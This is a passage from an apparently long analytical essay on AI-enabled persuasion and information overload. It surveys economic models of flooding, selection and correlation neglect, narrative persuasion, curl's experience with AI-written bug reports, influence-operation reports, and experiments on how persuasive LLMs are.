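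The simulation is more extreme than what happened, since real employers still paid something for tailoring. The comparison between periods could also reflect other changes, because AI altered coding work itself. Neither side in this contest had a resource advantage, because the writing tool came with a cheap subscription. The result is closer to neutralization, in which persuasion becomes easier for everyone and a sensible receiver stops listening. This hurts people who had something true to say and were once able to prove it.

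### Cheaper persuasion between rival elites

Employers can ignore a cover letter, but the public may be less able to ignore a government or party with much better persuasion tools. In *Polarization by Design*, Kunievsky (2025) models an elite that needs majority support for its policies and can pay to change public opinion. Each additional person costs more to persuade than the last. The elite wants one of two policies each year, depending on circumstances, and it doesn't know which it will want next year.

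A single elite in this position gains from a divided public. When opinion is split evenly, the elite can get a majority for either policy by persuading very few people. Kunievsky proves that such an elite never moves opinion away from an even split, and that it moves opinion toward an even split faster as persuasion gets cheaper.

An even split in public opinion becomes dangerous when two elites take turns in power and always want opposite policies, because the rival can use the split just as easily next year. The elite in power may therefore prefer to build a majority so large that the rival won't find it worthwhile to overturn. If moving a share *x* of the public takes resources worth 10*x*² and a preferred policy is worth 1, the rival will move at most 32% of the public, so a majority of 82% is safe. This protection is only partial, because circumstances may change and the elite that built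 the majority may then want the other policy.

A lower cost of persuasion raises the majority needed to be safe. If the cost falls below 4*x*², even unanimous support isn't safe. In Kunievsky's long-run simulations, high costs can preserve broad agreement, while low costs push opinion toward an even split, much as with a single elite.

Kunievsky gives both elites the same costs, but the two-period calculation extends easily to unequal costs. Suppose the poorer side's cost is 40*x*². That side will pay to move at most 16% of the public, so the richer side can protect its policy with a 66% majority, while the poorer side still needs 82% to protect its own. The richer side's advantage therefore lasts beyond the year in which it spends the money.

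People in this model change their minds because someone paid to persuade them. The model doesn't account for whether their views are correct, so it can't show whether cheap persuasion leaves them better informed. People in the model also can't discount what they hear, but filter AIs that made them harder to persuade would raise the cost of persuasion. With a single elite, that would slow the drift toward an even split. With two rival elites, it could also make it easier for whoever held power to lock in a majority.

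## Scarce attention and mass-produced messages

The example so far assumes that the patient reads every message she receives. Real people skip most of their messages, and AI has made it easy to send them far more. A persuader can therefore win without a convincing argument if its messages take up the time she would have spent reading better ones.

Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, described the underlying problem in 1971: "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention." In the passage, which the blog Conversable Economist (2015) quotes, Simon compares information to his neighbors' fast-breeding rabbits. Too much information leaves readers short of attention, just as too many rabbits cause a shortage of lettuce.

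### Reading 20 messages out of 1,000

Suppose a person receives 1,000 messages, of which 10 are useful, and has time to read 20. If she picks at random, she finds 0.2 useful messages on average. A filter AI that passes 90% of useful messages and 5% of junk raises this to about 3.1. If senders then produce ten times as much junk, the same filter gets her only about 0.36:

| Messages received | Useful ones left to pick from | Junk left to pick from | Useful ones she finds |
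|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000, no filter | 10 | 990 | 0.2 |
| 1,000, with filter | 9 | about 50 | 3.1 |
| Ten times the junk, no filter | 10 | 9,900 | 0.02 |
| Ten times the junk, same filter | 9 | 495 | 0.36 |
| Ten times the junk, stricter filter | 6 | about 50 | 2.2 |

The stricter filter in the last row passes only 0.5% of junk, but it also blocks four of the ten useful messages. To get her back to 3.1, a filter would have to pass a tenth as much junk without blocking any more useful messages.

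The original filter also does little to discourage people who send junk for profit. It blocks 95% of junk, but the rest competes with far fewer messages for her attention, so the share she reads of all the junk sent falls only from 2% to 1.7%.

### Why cheap sending fills the mailbox

Van Zandt argued in *Information Overload in a Network of Targeted Communication* (2004) that human receivers become the main bottleneck as communication gets cheaper. His model gives each receiver a fixed amount of attention. In *Information Congestion* (2008), Anderson and de Palma instead let receivers choose how much to read.

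In their model, senders differ in how much they earn if she reads their message. Each message costs γ to send, and she can't tell messages apart before opening them. If she reads φ of the *n* messages she receives, senders keep joining in until the last one just breaks even:

(φ / *n*) × π(*n*) = γ

where π(*n*) is what that last sender earns from a message she reads. She keeps reading until the effort of opening one more message equals the average benefit she expects from it.

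For example, suppose 1,000 firms could write to her. The first firm earns $1 if she reads its message, and the amount falls evenly to zero for the last firm. She gains the same amount as the firm from each message she reads. Reading a tenth message takes 25 cents' worth of effort, a twentieth takes 50 cents' worth, and so on.

| Cost of sending | Messages sent | Average value of a message | Messages she reads | Her net benefit |
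|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cents | 258 | 87 cents | 35 | $15.20 |
| 1 cent | 719 | 64 cents | 26 | $8.20 |
| 0.1 cents | 954 | 52 cents | 21 | $5.50 |

When sending messages costs less, firms with less to offer start sending them too. The average message is then worth less to the recipient, so she reads fewer. Anderson and de Palma compare this to overfishing, because each firm ignores how its message hurts other firms' chances of being read. The recipient adds to the problem because she stops reading without considering what the firms lose.

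The firms that earn most in this example are also the most useful to her. When profit and usefulness conflict, Anderson and de Palma find a "Gresham's law of junk mail", named after the rule that bad money drives out good. The most profitable senders keep adding messages until the last one barely breaks even, and by then a less profitable sender would lose money by writing. A company that earns $500 from each patient who switches drugs can afford to write even when the chance that she reads the message is tiny, while a charity with better advice about diet can't. If the profitable messages aren't worth opening, she reads nothing, and no sender can reach her through that channel.

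This amounts to a resource shift even if nobody's message is persuasive, because money decides which messages she has a chance to read.

### Burying a message instead of answering it

A lone defense lawyer could hold off fifty prosecutors because the judge saw all the evidence. When attention is limited, one sender can in effect hide what another has revealed. Suppose the maker of the old drug sends the patient one rebuttal, the new drug's company sends 19 messages, and she reads 20. She is certain to see the rebuttal. If the company sends 199 messages instead, she has only a 10% chance of seeing it. The extra messages lower her chance even if they are true, unpersuasive, and unrelated to the drug.

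In her 2018 book *Censored*, about the Chinese internet, the political scientist Margaret Roberts calls this tactic flooding. She treats it as a form of censorship, alongside frightening people into silence and making information slow or awkward to reach. Flooding doesn't require deleting anything, so readers may not realize they have missed something.

A filter AI can counter flooding better than the 1,000-message example suggests, because the filter in that example judged each message separately. A filter that compared all 200 messages might detect that 199 of them make the same few points, merge those, and put the rebuttal beside them. This gets harder if a persuader AI writes each message to look like it comes from a different source and adds something new.

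### Managing an inattentive reader

Economists call a reader rationally inattentive if she weighs the benefit of paying attention against the effort it takes. *Attention Manipulation and Information Overload* (Persson, 2013) shows that interested parties then have a reason to manipulate her attention as well as what they tell her. Competition between suppliers of information can leave her knowing less, because together they overload her. A single supplier may also overload her on purpose.

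Suppose the law makes the drug company disclose a serious side effect. If its leaflet contains five facts and the patient reads all five, she learns about it. If the company adds 35 true but trivial facts and she still reads only five, chosen at random, she has a one in eight chance of learning about it. Unraveling doesn't protect her, because the company has withheld nothing. She could treat a long leaflet as a warning, but only if the makers of safer drugs have a reason to keep theirs short.

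In a later version of the paper, Persson (2017) separates this kind of obfuscation from "complexification", in which a firm makes the product itself harder to understand. Rules that require a simple format may stop obfuscation but can fail against complexification, so regulators may need to control how firms design products. A filter AI should handle the leaflet well, since it can read 40 facts as easily as five. It could also work out what a complicated insurance plan would cost its user, if it knew enough about how she would use the plan.

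Whether an extra competitor informs such a reader depends largely on how much attention she has left. A new sender can add to what she knows if she would read more messages than she already gets. If she is already skipping messages, the new message mostly replaces another, and she gains only if it is better than the one it replaces.

### Bug reports after AI

Strangers send reports of security flaws to open-source software projects, and someone has to check each one. The records of curl, a data-transfer program with billions of installations, show how AI changed this work. The program's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025) that a team of seven assessed the three or four reports that came in each week. The project paid people who reported genuine flaws.

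During 2025 the curl project received growing numbers of AI-written vulnerability reports, some describing crashes that never happened in functions that didn't exist. The share of reports that the team confirmed fell from over 15% to under 5%, according to the Russian news report *curl возобновляет приём отчётов об уязвимостях после месячного перерыва* (2026). The theory predicts this when messages become easier to send.

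The project stopped paying for reports on February 1, 2026, but they kept coming and got much better. Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that volume soon doubled again, the share confirmed as real vulnerabilities returned to about 15%, and nearly every report showed signs of AI assistance. Willison, in *The pressure* (2026), quotes Stenberg as saying that the team was getting more than one report a day by late May. These figures imply about one real vulnerability a week, compared with perhaps one every six weeks in late 2025.

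Anderson and de Palma's model doesn't predict this recovery, because it holds the value of each sender's message fixed. AI made it easier to find real flaws as well as to write reports. Ending the payments probably helped too, but the AI tools were improving at the same time, so it is hard to say how much.

Better reports did not end the shortage of attention. In an October 2026 talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg said that higher-quality reports take longer to check. He quoted an example from Contrast Security in which an AI scan of a large program cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At half an hour each, reviewing them would cost $128,000, or about $36 per finding, compared with 9 cents to produce each one.

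The curl team took no reports in July. In October, when about ten a day were arriving, it decided to handle low- and medium-severity reports in public, where outsiders could help assess them, as Stenberg announced in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026). Some people have told him to ignore AI-written reports. He replied in *ignore the slop* (2026) that they are typically accurate, so ignoring them would leave users exposed. An AI filter might not help much yet, because by his account AI is very good at finding bugs but still weak at judging which ones threaten security.

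Google had a worse experience. On October 1, 2026, it stopped accepting product vulnerability reports through its open-source reward program because most of the automated submissions were invalid (Markovic, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*, 2026). Google was still paying for reports, which may explain part of the difference. If a report costs 9 cents to generate and has a one in a thousand chance of earning $500, it is worth sending. Bad reports can also bury good ones even when nobody intends it. *AI Bug Report Slop Floods Apple And Hides A $200K MacOS Flaw* (Leong, 2026) describes a valuable report to Apple that got lost among AI-written ones.

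### Public comments and complaints

US government agencies invite public comments on proposed rules and have a partial defense against large numbers of them. Marcum and Paine note in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* (2026) that the law requires agencies to consider the substance of the arguments, but not the number of comments. A thousand copies of one argument should therefore count for no more than one. But someone still has to find the few comments that could improve the rule, and Marcum and Paine warn that a high total can obscure them.

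Journalists do pay attention to comment totals, and people could inflate these without AI. Marcum and Haddad (2026), in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, explain that anyone who attached a file could claim that it represented up to 999,999 people, and the website added that number to its count. When they tested this, one count rose from 310 to over a million by the next day. Reporters cited 500,000 comments on a proposed rule about research grants, which had actually drawn about 164,000. GSA, which runs the website, removed the question about how many people a file represented in September 2026.

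AI makes writing easier, which also helps people who have something to say but struggle to say it. Complaints to the US consumer finance regulator had risen fivefold by September 2026, which *Generative AI Complaints to CFPB Rose Fivefold* (Chen, 2026) attributes to ordinary people using AI to file them. The rise alone doesn't show how many complaints had merit. If many did, treating the extra ones as junk would harm the people AI had helped to complain.

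### Influence campaigns with small audiences

OpenAI publishes reports on political influence campaigns that used its models, and many describe campaigns that produced a lot of content that hardly anyone noticed. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from October 2026, covers one Iranian and one Russian campaign. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the Iranian operators generated batches of social media comments, which drew few likes, views or replies.

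The same operators did better with a much smaller number of articles. Writing as seven invented journalists, they placed or republished nearly 100 in about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost 2 million Facebook followers. The Russian operators set up a fake research center and forged leaked documents, and some of their claims spread widely enough to prompt official denials. An established outlet already has readers, so a campaign that fools its editor doesn't have to compete for attention one comment at a time. Elaborate fronts can also fail. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a fake think tank whose audiences appear to have been relatively small.

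Likes and views are a poor measure of flooding, because a comment that nobody likes can still push another one down the page. OpenAI's *Operation "High Five"* (2025) describes a marketing company in the Philippines that posted thousands of short comments praising President Marcos or attacking his vice president. The company's prompts showed that it wanted to "inundate" the comment sections under news stories on Facebook. OpenAI judged the effort partially successful at best. In another campaign, targeting associates of the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny, OpenAI found that replies from unrelated people usually outnumbered the AI-written ones.

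These cases give some reassurance that volume alone doesn't bring much influence. But OpenAI can describe only the campaigns it has caught, and better-hidden ones may also be better at attracting readers. Not all of the known campaigns failed, either. In one, OpenAI found that the main account's posts on X typically got around 10,000 views each, though the network behind it had written many of the comments itself and may have faked some of the views.

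### Charging senders for attention

The standard economic remedy is to make messages more expensive to send. In the example of 1,000 firms, a tax that raised the cost of a message from 0.1 cents to 1 cent would raise the reader's net benefit from $5.50 to $8.20. The firms' combined profit would fall from about $10.00 to $9.20, but the tax would bring in about $6.50, more than enough to compensate them. Anderson and de Palma prove that a small tax raises total welfare if some messages go unread and more profitable messages are at least as useful to the reader as less profitable ones. If she already reads everything, a small subsidy is better.

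Van Zandt's main argument is that senders may gain even without compensation, because a fee leads them to do the screening, and they know what their messages contain. Suppose one company sells a blood pressure drug, another sells an asthma inhaler, and there is one patient for each product. Each patient reads one message. A company earns $10 if the right patient reads its message and $1 if the wrong one does. When sending is free, both companies write to both patients and expect to earn $5.50 each. With a fee of 60 cents per message, neither writes to the wrong patient, and each makes $9.40.

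Fees work much less well when the more profitable messages are the less useful ones, as they often will be in a persuasion contest. If one in a hundred readers switches drugs and each switch earns the company $500, the company makes an average of $5 per reader. A fee of $1 might silence the charity but not the company. In Anderson and de Palma's model, raising the cost of sending can then make the reader open fewer messages, and in some cases the channel shrinks drastically. Their welfare measure also counts senders' profits as a social benefit, which makes little sense when the profit comes from misleading a patient.

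Anderson and de Palma also discuss letting each person set her own price for being contacted. They find that she would charge too much, because she ignores what the senders lose. A monopoly gatekeeper, such as a phone company, would keep the money and ignore her annoyance rather than the senders' losses. It does better than personal pricing only when that annoyance is moderate.

An attention bond is more promising for senders who have useful things to say but little money. Van Alstyne and colleagues proposed the idea in 2004. As Anderson and de Palma describe it, the sender puts down a deposit and gets it back only if the receiver likes the message. With a $1 bond, a message that 90% of receivers like costs the sender 10 cents on average, while one that 1% like costs 99 cents.

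But if the reader keeps the forfeited bonds, she can claim to dislike every message, and honest senders will stop writing to her. She may also like a flattering or misleading message as much as a useful one. A filter AI that could commit to a published rule might solve the first problem and reduce the second by checking a message's claims and returning the bond if they were true.

Even a refundable charge on bug reports and public comments could keep out people who have found a real problem but can't afford the deposit. Instead of charging, the curl project now rations attention by letting each contributor have only two proposed code changes open at once, whether or not they used AI (Stenberg, *Daniel's week*, October 24, 2026). This limit doesn't directly favor rich contributors, but it works only if people can't easily contribute under several names.

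## Receivers who misread evidence

The patients and judges in most of the earlier models apply Bayes' rule correctly, even when they lack facts about the sender. Real people often make systematic mistakes, sometimes even when they know exactly how a sender chose the evidence. A rival persuader can correct some of these mistakes, but it can also exploit them or replace one with another.

### Forgetting what isn't on the screen

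Selection neglect means treating the evidence one sees as representative and ignoring how someone chose it. This is why a single favorable result could still move a patient to 60% in the ten-trials example. In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke (2020) measured selection neglect in a laboratory at the University of Bonn.

Participants earned money for estimating the average of six numbers drawn by a computer, each equally likely to be 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 or 150. Each participant saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed all the other numbers on the same side of 100 as the guess, and usually hid the rest. Participants knew this rule and had to answer questions about it correctly before starting.

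In one round, the first number was 150, and participants who guessed "above" then saw 110, 150 and 110. The two hidden numbers had to be below 100, so their expected value was 70 each, and the best estimate was 110. Someone who averaged only the four visible numbers would say 130. The mean answer was 119, compared with 110 in a control group that saw a 70 in place of each hidden number.

Enke describes each answer as a mixture of the correct estimate and the naive one:

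answer = (1 − χ) × correct estimate + χ × average of visible numbers

The mean of 119 hides a split between two groups of participants. For about 60% of participants, the best-fitting χ was at or near 0 (correct reasoning) or 1 (complete neglect). Few consistently made a partial correction.

Participants neglected the hidden numbers mostly because they didn't think of them, not because the arithmetic was too hard. When Enke asked what ten numbers from one side of 100 would average, almost 80% answered correctly. A one-line hint to pay attention to the hidden numbers cut the median χ from 0.5 to 0.1 and the mean from 0.5 to 0.3. Six practice tasks with feedback made no difference. Neglect was also worse when participants had more numbers to process, so a persuader AI might increase it by sending more figures.

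A rival can fix this mistake if it has room to show what the first side left out. Suppose six of the trials in the ten-trials example were favorable. Since each trial points the right way 60% of the time, all ten together justify a probability of 69%. If the company shows only the six favorable results, a patient who neglects selection arrives at 92%. If a rival then publishes the other four, she moves to the correct 69% without thinking about selection. But if each side can show her only three results, she sees a tie and stays at 50%. If the company can show all six and the rival only one, she ends up at 88%.

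### Taking silence at face value

Unraveling requires the receiver to treat silence as bad news. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this in a simple game and found that senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news. Without repeated feedback, many receivers weren't suspicious enough of undisclosed information. Senders were right on average about how receivers would react, and how much they withheld depended strongly on the reactions they expected.

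A few trusting receivers can be enough to stop the unraveling. Suppose a drug's quality is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, and the company wants patients' average estimate to be as high as possible. Half the patients assume a silent company's drug is of average quality, 3. The other half work out which companies stay silent. Companies with drugs of quality 1 and 2 then say nothing. The careful patients put a silent company's drug at 1.5 and the trusting ones put it at 3, for an average of 2.25, so a company with a drug of quality 2 does better by staying silent. The trusting patients overrate these drugs by 1.5 points on average. The careful patients are also worse off, because they can no longer tell a drug of quality 1 from one of quality 2.

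A VoxEU column on voluntary disclosure concludes that policymakers should help customers "understand the sound of silence". A filter AI could do this for its user if it also checked whether the silent side could have afforded to disclose.

### Counting one piece of evidence five times

Correlation neglect means treating pieces of evidence as independent when they come from the same source. Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, give the news media as the prime example, because outlets retell each other's stories and readers count each retelling as new evidence.

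In Enke and Zimmermann's main comparison, with 47 people in each group, the median participant scored 0.68 on a scale where 0 is correct and 1 is complete neglect. With independent signals, the median was 0.05. Neglect was almost the same at higher stakes, at 0.65, but the median was zero when the problem was simpler. Most participants had the mathematical skill to answer correctly, and drawing their attention to the underlying independent signals had a large effect.

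Suppose an AI persuader has one item of evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, which moves a prior of 50% to 60%. It sends the patient five versions of the item under five names. She should still be at 60%, since all five repeat the same evidence. If she treats them as independent, her odds rise to 1.5⁵, or about 7.6 to 1, which is a probability of 88%. A sixth version takes her past 90%, the strict standard of proof that protected her so well earlier.

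Levy, Moreno de Barreda and Razin, in *Persuasion with Correlation Neglect*, work out how far a sender can take this. The receiver in their model knows exactly how reliable each message is on its own, and her only mistake is to treat the messages as independent. Their formula gives these results for the prosecutor, who again chooses the best possible investigation but can now send the judge several copies of each report:

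| Copies of each report | Innocent defendants reported "guilty" | Convictions per 100 | Right verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 60 | 70% |
| 2 | 65% | 76 | 54% |
| 5 | 84% | 89 | 41% |
| 10 | 92% | 94 | 36% |

With ten copies, each "guilty" report is very weak evidence, and the judge knows it. But she thinks ten weak reports add up to a strong one. She would do far better to hear nothing and acquit everyone.

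A sender can also mislead the receiver in both directions. Suppose a claim is equally likely to be true or false, and the sender has ten sources, each of which is right 60% of the time. When the claim is true, he has all ten support it one-third of the time. The other two-thirds of the time, four support it and six oppose it. Each source is still right 60% of the time, as the receiver expects. But when she sees four against six, she lowers her probability to about 31%, although the claim is true. He does the reverse when the claim is false, so he fools her two-thirds of the time. With a single source, he could fool her at most one-third of the time if he wanted to move her probability at least as far as 1 in 3 or 2 in 3.

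Levy and colleagues prove that with enough sources, the sender can give such a receiver almost any belief, whatever the truth is. They call this a worst case because the receiver suspects no coordination and the sender can commit to his scheme.

### Rival campaigns and voters who count messages

Adding a rival helps these receivers less than it helps Bayesian ones. Levy, Moreno de Barreda and Razin, in *Polarized extremes and the confused centre*, model two campaigns competing for undecided voters. Each campaign coordinates half of *n* outlets, and each outlet's messages must be right with probability *p*. Rational voters would learn the truth. Voters with correlation neglect go with whichever side has more messages, and they choose wrongly with probability

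2*n*(1 − *p*)² / (*n* + 2)

If each message is right 60% of the time, voters make the wrong choice 27% of the time with ten messages and 31% with a hundred. If the hundred messages were independent, voters would choose wrongly only about 2% of the time. These figures assume that voters who see a tie choose correctly, perhaps because they then check the facts for themselves.

More messages make things worse because each campaign tries to send more favorable messages than the other. If one side's number were predictable, the other could arrange to send just enough to beat it. Both therefore randomize, which obscures the truth. Competition is still better than a monopoly, since a single campaign that controlled all ten outlets would mislead voters 33% of the time, always in its own favor. A rival removes that overall bias, but voters are still confused. Committed supporters, who hear only their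 own side, drift further toward it on average.

The campaigns in this model have equal numbers of outlets. Suppose instead that each side has one genuine item of equal strength, but one side sends five versions and the other sends one. The evidence cancels out, so the patient should stay at 50%, but she moves to 84% in favor of the side with more copies. This is a resource shift, and an honest rival can undo it only by making copies of its own. Levy and colleagues similarly found, in an earlier paper on media owners, that an owner's power to bias readers grows with the number of outlets.

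### Which results of Bayesian persuasion survive

*Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (de Clippel and Zhang, 2022) shows that a sender can still use concavification under a large class of mistaken updating rules, including many that economists use to describe biased people. Concavification finds the sender's best achievable payoff by taking the lowest concave curve that lies on or above a graph of payoffs. Here, the graph plots the sender's payoff against the belief a correct reasoner would hold, with the payoff calculated from how the receiver acts on her distorted version of that belief.

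For instance, suppose the judge is stubborn and moves only halfway from her prior toward the correct belief. To raise her belief in guilt from 30% to 50%, the prosecutor needs evidence that justifies a belief of 70%. He can then convict at most 43 defendants in 100, and she is right 87% of the time. Her stubbornness has the same effect as a 70% standard of proof. If she instead overreacts and moves one and a half times as far as she should, evidence that justifies a belief of 43% is enough. He can then convict up to 69 defendants in 100, and she is right only 61% of the time.

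So the method still works, but the receiver loses two protections. Her average belief no longer has to equal her prior, and seeing evidence can leave her worse off than seeing none.

A Bayesian reaches the same belief whether a body of evidence arrives all at once or in installments, but someone who misjudges each installment may not. In *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, Azrieli and Das (2025) find that a sender never gains from sequential disclosure when the receiver is Bayesian, but often does when the receiver updates differently. An AI that talks to someone over many weeks has many chances to choose the order in which it presents evidence.

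### Selling an interpretation of known facts

A persuader may not need to hide or repeat anything if the receiver is unsure what the facts mean. In *Using Models to Persuade*, Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2021) study a persuader who supplies a "model", an account of how the known facts came about. The receiver adopts whichever account makes those facts most likely, given her prior beliefs.

In their main example, an entrepreneur's first two companies failed and the next three succeeded. An investor initially considers every success rate from 0 to 100% equally likely. The entrepreneur's success rate never actually changed, so the record implies a 57% chance that the next company will succeed. The persuader claims that the entrepreneur changed after the second failure, so only the last three companies count, which raises the estimate to 80%. The investor accepts this false account because it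 fits the record better: this exact record had a probability of 8.3% under the persuader's account and 1.7% under the true one.

More data doesn't necessarily protect the receiver, because a longer record gives the persuader more points at which to claim that something changed. He can choose his story after seeing the results, which is his main advantage. His main constraint is that a story that fits the facts well makes them unsurprising, and unsurprising facts don't justify a large change in belief.

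Hearing the truth from someone else may not help much either. If the investor will consider any story at all, Schwartzstein and Sunderam calculate that a persuader can get her to 99% even when she also hears the true account. He could say that the top sixtieth of entrepreneurs always produce this record and the rest never do. This story is absurd, but it fits the record as well as the true account, under which the record had a one in 60 chance of occurring.

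An adviser who wanted her to reach the correct 57% would do better to tell her a false story that leads to that figure than to tell her the truth. The best such story fits the record 29 times better than the truth does, and it limits the persuader to 76%. This is a problem for a loyal filter, since telling its user only true stories may leave her with less accurate beliefs.

Two persuaders with opposite aims neutralize the evidence. Whenever one tells a story that moves the investor's belief, the other can offer one that fits the record better and moves her belief less. The process ends with a story under which the record was bound to happen whatever the entrepreneur's ability, so the investor learns nothing from it and her belief returns to 50%. These persuaders can only reinterpret facts, unlike the rivals who could prove facts and led a Bayesian judge to the truth.

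That result is extreme because she will accept any story. By the same logic, she would stay at 50% after 50 successes in a row. When people will consider only some interpretations, competition may cancel only part of the evidence's effect. Schwartzstein and Sunderam's receivers also never invent their own explanations or wonder why a biased person is offering one. The main results still hold, though, in a version where receivers require a biased persuader's explanation to fit the evidence better.

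*The perils of a coherent narrative* (Ispano, 2023) considers a more careful receiver, who gets the interpretation before the news and accepts it only if it doesn't distort how often each piece of news should arrive. This test limits exaggeration but still allows some. In the original drug example, honest reports are favorable 38% of the time, and a favorable report justifies a 63% probability that the drug is good. The company could claim that the trial never misses a good drug and gives a favorable result for only 11% of bad ones. This claim also predicts favorable reports 38% of the time, so it passes the test, but it makes a favorable report seem to justify a probability of 79%.

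People may also choose between stories by how hopeful they are. Kfir Eliaz and Ran Spiegler modeled public policy debates this way in 2020. According to Schwartzstein and Sunderam, a narrative in this model is a diagram of what causes what, and the public favors "hopeful narratives".

Suppose 64% of patients on the new drug have their blood pressure under control, compared with 46% on the old one. One causal diagram has an arrow from the drug to the result. In another, younger patients are more likely to get the new drug and also tend to do better on either drug. Age explains the entire gap if control rates are 70% for younger patients and 40% for older ones on either drug, and younger patients make up 80% of the new drug's users but only 20% of the old drug's. Only the first diagram implies that switching would help the patient, so a rival with the correct account may lose to the company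 even if nobody disputes the figures.

### Which mistakes a filter could repair

Duplicates look like the easiest problem for a filter AI. If it traces five messages to one trial and presents them as one item, the patient's estimate drops from 88% back to 60%. It has to trace the evidence rather than just compare the wording, because similar messages could come from five separate trials of the same strength, which would justify 88%.

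Coordinated sources are harder to catch. In the scheme with ten sources, no message has to copy another, and a split of four to six looks ordinary. The pattern is visible only over many cases. Ten independent sources that are each right 60% of the time would all agree less than 1% of the time, but these all agree a third of the time. A filter that pooled records across many users could detect this. If it also learned the scheme, it could work out the truth every time, because four in favor always means the claim is true and six always means it is false.

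For selection neglect and silence, the filter could add a line such as "this company registered ten trials and has shown you one". Enke's hint worked fairly well although it didn't say what was missing, so a specific notice might do better. But his participants already knew how the computer chose the numbers, while a filter would have to work out from incomplete registers how the company chose its trials. A filter could also help by making the evidence shorter and simpler, since complexity made both kinds of neglect worse.

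A list of sources doesn't correct a misleading interpretation of facts that everyone accepts. The filter could test the story on new cases, for example by checking whether other entrepreneurs with two early failures went on to succeed 80% of the time. It could also record each prediction and compare it with what happened. Schwartzstein and Sunderam find that new data sometimes constrains persuaders, but that in the settings studied, persuaders still gain because they can revise the story as results come in. For the blood pressure figures, the filter could compare patients of the same age and show that the gap disappears. That would correct a patient who hadn't thought of age, but it might not persuade one who preferred the company's account because it gave her more hope.

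## Experiments with AI persuaders and AI defenders

Most experiments on AI persuasion test a persuader with no opponent. A volunteer rates a policy or a candidate, chats with an AI that argues for one side, and then gives a new rating. These experiments measure the kind of influence that a drug company's AI, for example, might have on a patient who has no AI to filter its claims. A smaller number of experiments add a warning, a second adviser or an opponent, which makes them better evidence about contests between two agents loyal to opposing principals.

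### How far one AI can move one person

In an early experiment, 820 people debated either each other or OpenAI's GPT-4, and some opponents received personal information about the person they were facing. *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that people who debated GPT-4 with this information had 81.7% higher odds of agreeing more with their opponent afterwards than people who debated another human. An increase of that size would raise a 50% chance to about 65%. Without the personal information, GPT-4 raised the odds by 21.3%, a difference that could have been due to chance.

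Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 participants. Further training made an existing model up to 51% more persuasive, and changing its instructions made it up to 27% more persuasive. Both methods mattered more than personalization or model size. They worked by getting the model to use more information, but a check of 466,769 of the models' claims found that they also made that information less accurate. A company that picks its AI purely for persuasiveness may therefore end up with a less truthful one.

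Hause Lin and colleagues tested AI persuasion during three elections in *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, which *Nature* published in December 2025. Each participant talked to an AI that supported one of the two leading candidates. Before the 2024 US election, over 2,300 Americans had conversations that lasted about six minutes. According to AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, the pro-Harris AI moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris on a 100-point scale, about four times the average effect of political advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* instead attributes the shift of nearly four points to Harris voters who talked to a pro-Trump bot. The American conversations seldom changed how people planned to vote. In Canada and Poland, the shift in support was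 about 10 points.

Human persuaders do worse than AI in text conversations, even when they are strongly motivated. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, compared language models with people who had a financial incentive to persuade. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* compared AI with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI still shifted people's views on British policy by 4.6 percentage points more than the debaters did. It beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points and members of the public by 8.2.

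The AI's advantage seems to come from the quantity of information it supplies. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching, and the number of checkable claims it made in a conversation dropped from about 37 to 12. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. Participants were also very bad at spotting inaccuracy. Their sense that a persuader had lied was almost uncorrelated with the share of its claims that were false.

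This suggests that a filter AI could protect its user by shortening messages, though it might have to cut very deeply to help much, and it would then cut good evidence too. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an AI tried to talk people out of conspiracy theories. Asking it to be concise roughly halved the length of its replies and removed about a third of its claims, with no detectable loss of persuasion. The AI became much less persuasive only when it was told to avoid evidence and reasoned counterarguments.

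Whether AI can change what people do is less clear. In the fundraising part of *AI out-persuades expert humans*, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to an AI gave about 15 pence more than those who had talked to a canvasser. But in an experiment with 572 participants, *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) found that neither AI nor human advice changed how people divided a possible £97 prize between themselves and a malaria charity. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) studied 14,779 British adults, who could sign real petitions and donate money. It measured behavior separately from attitudes because the two don't always change together. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found that how AI persuaders compared with human ones depended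 heavily on context.

A change of opinion also doesn't show whether someone has become better informed. *DeliberationBench* (2026) offers one way to check, by comparing the effects of AI conversations with those of deliberative polls, in which people study and discuss an issue before giving their views. Conversations with six language models shifted opinions in much the same way as the polls. This is encouraging if deliberation is a good standard, but a drug company would have no reason to make its AI imitate deliberation.

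### Warnings and live defenders

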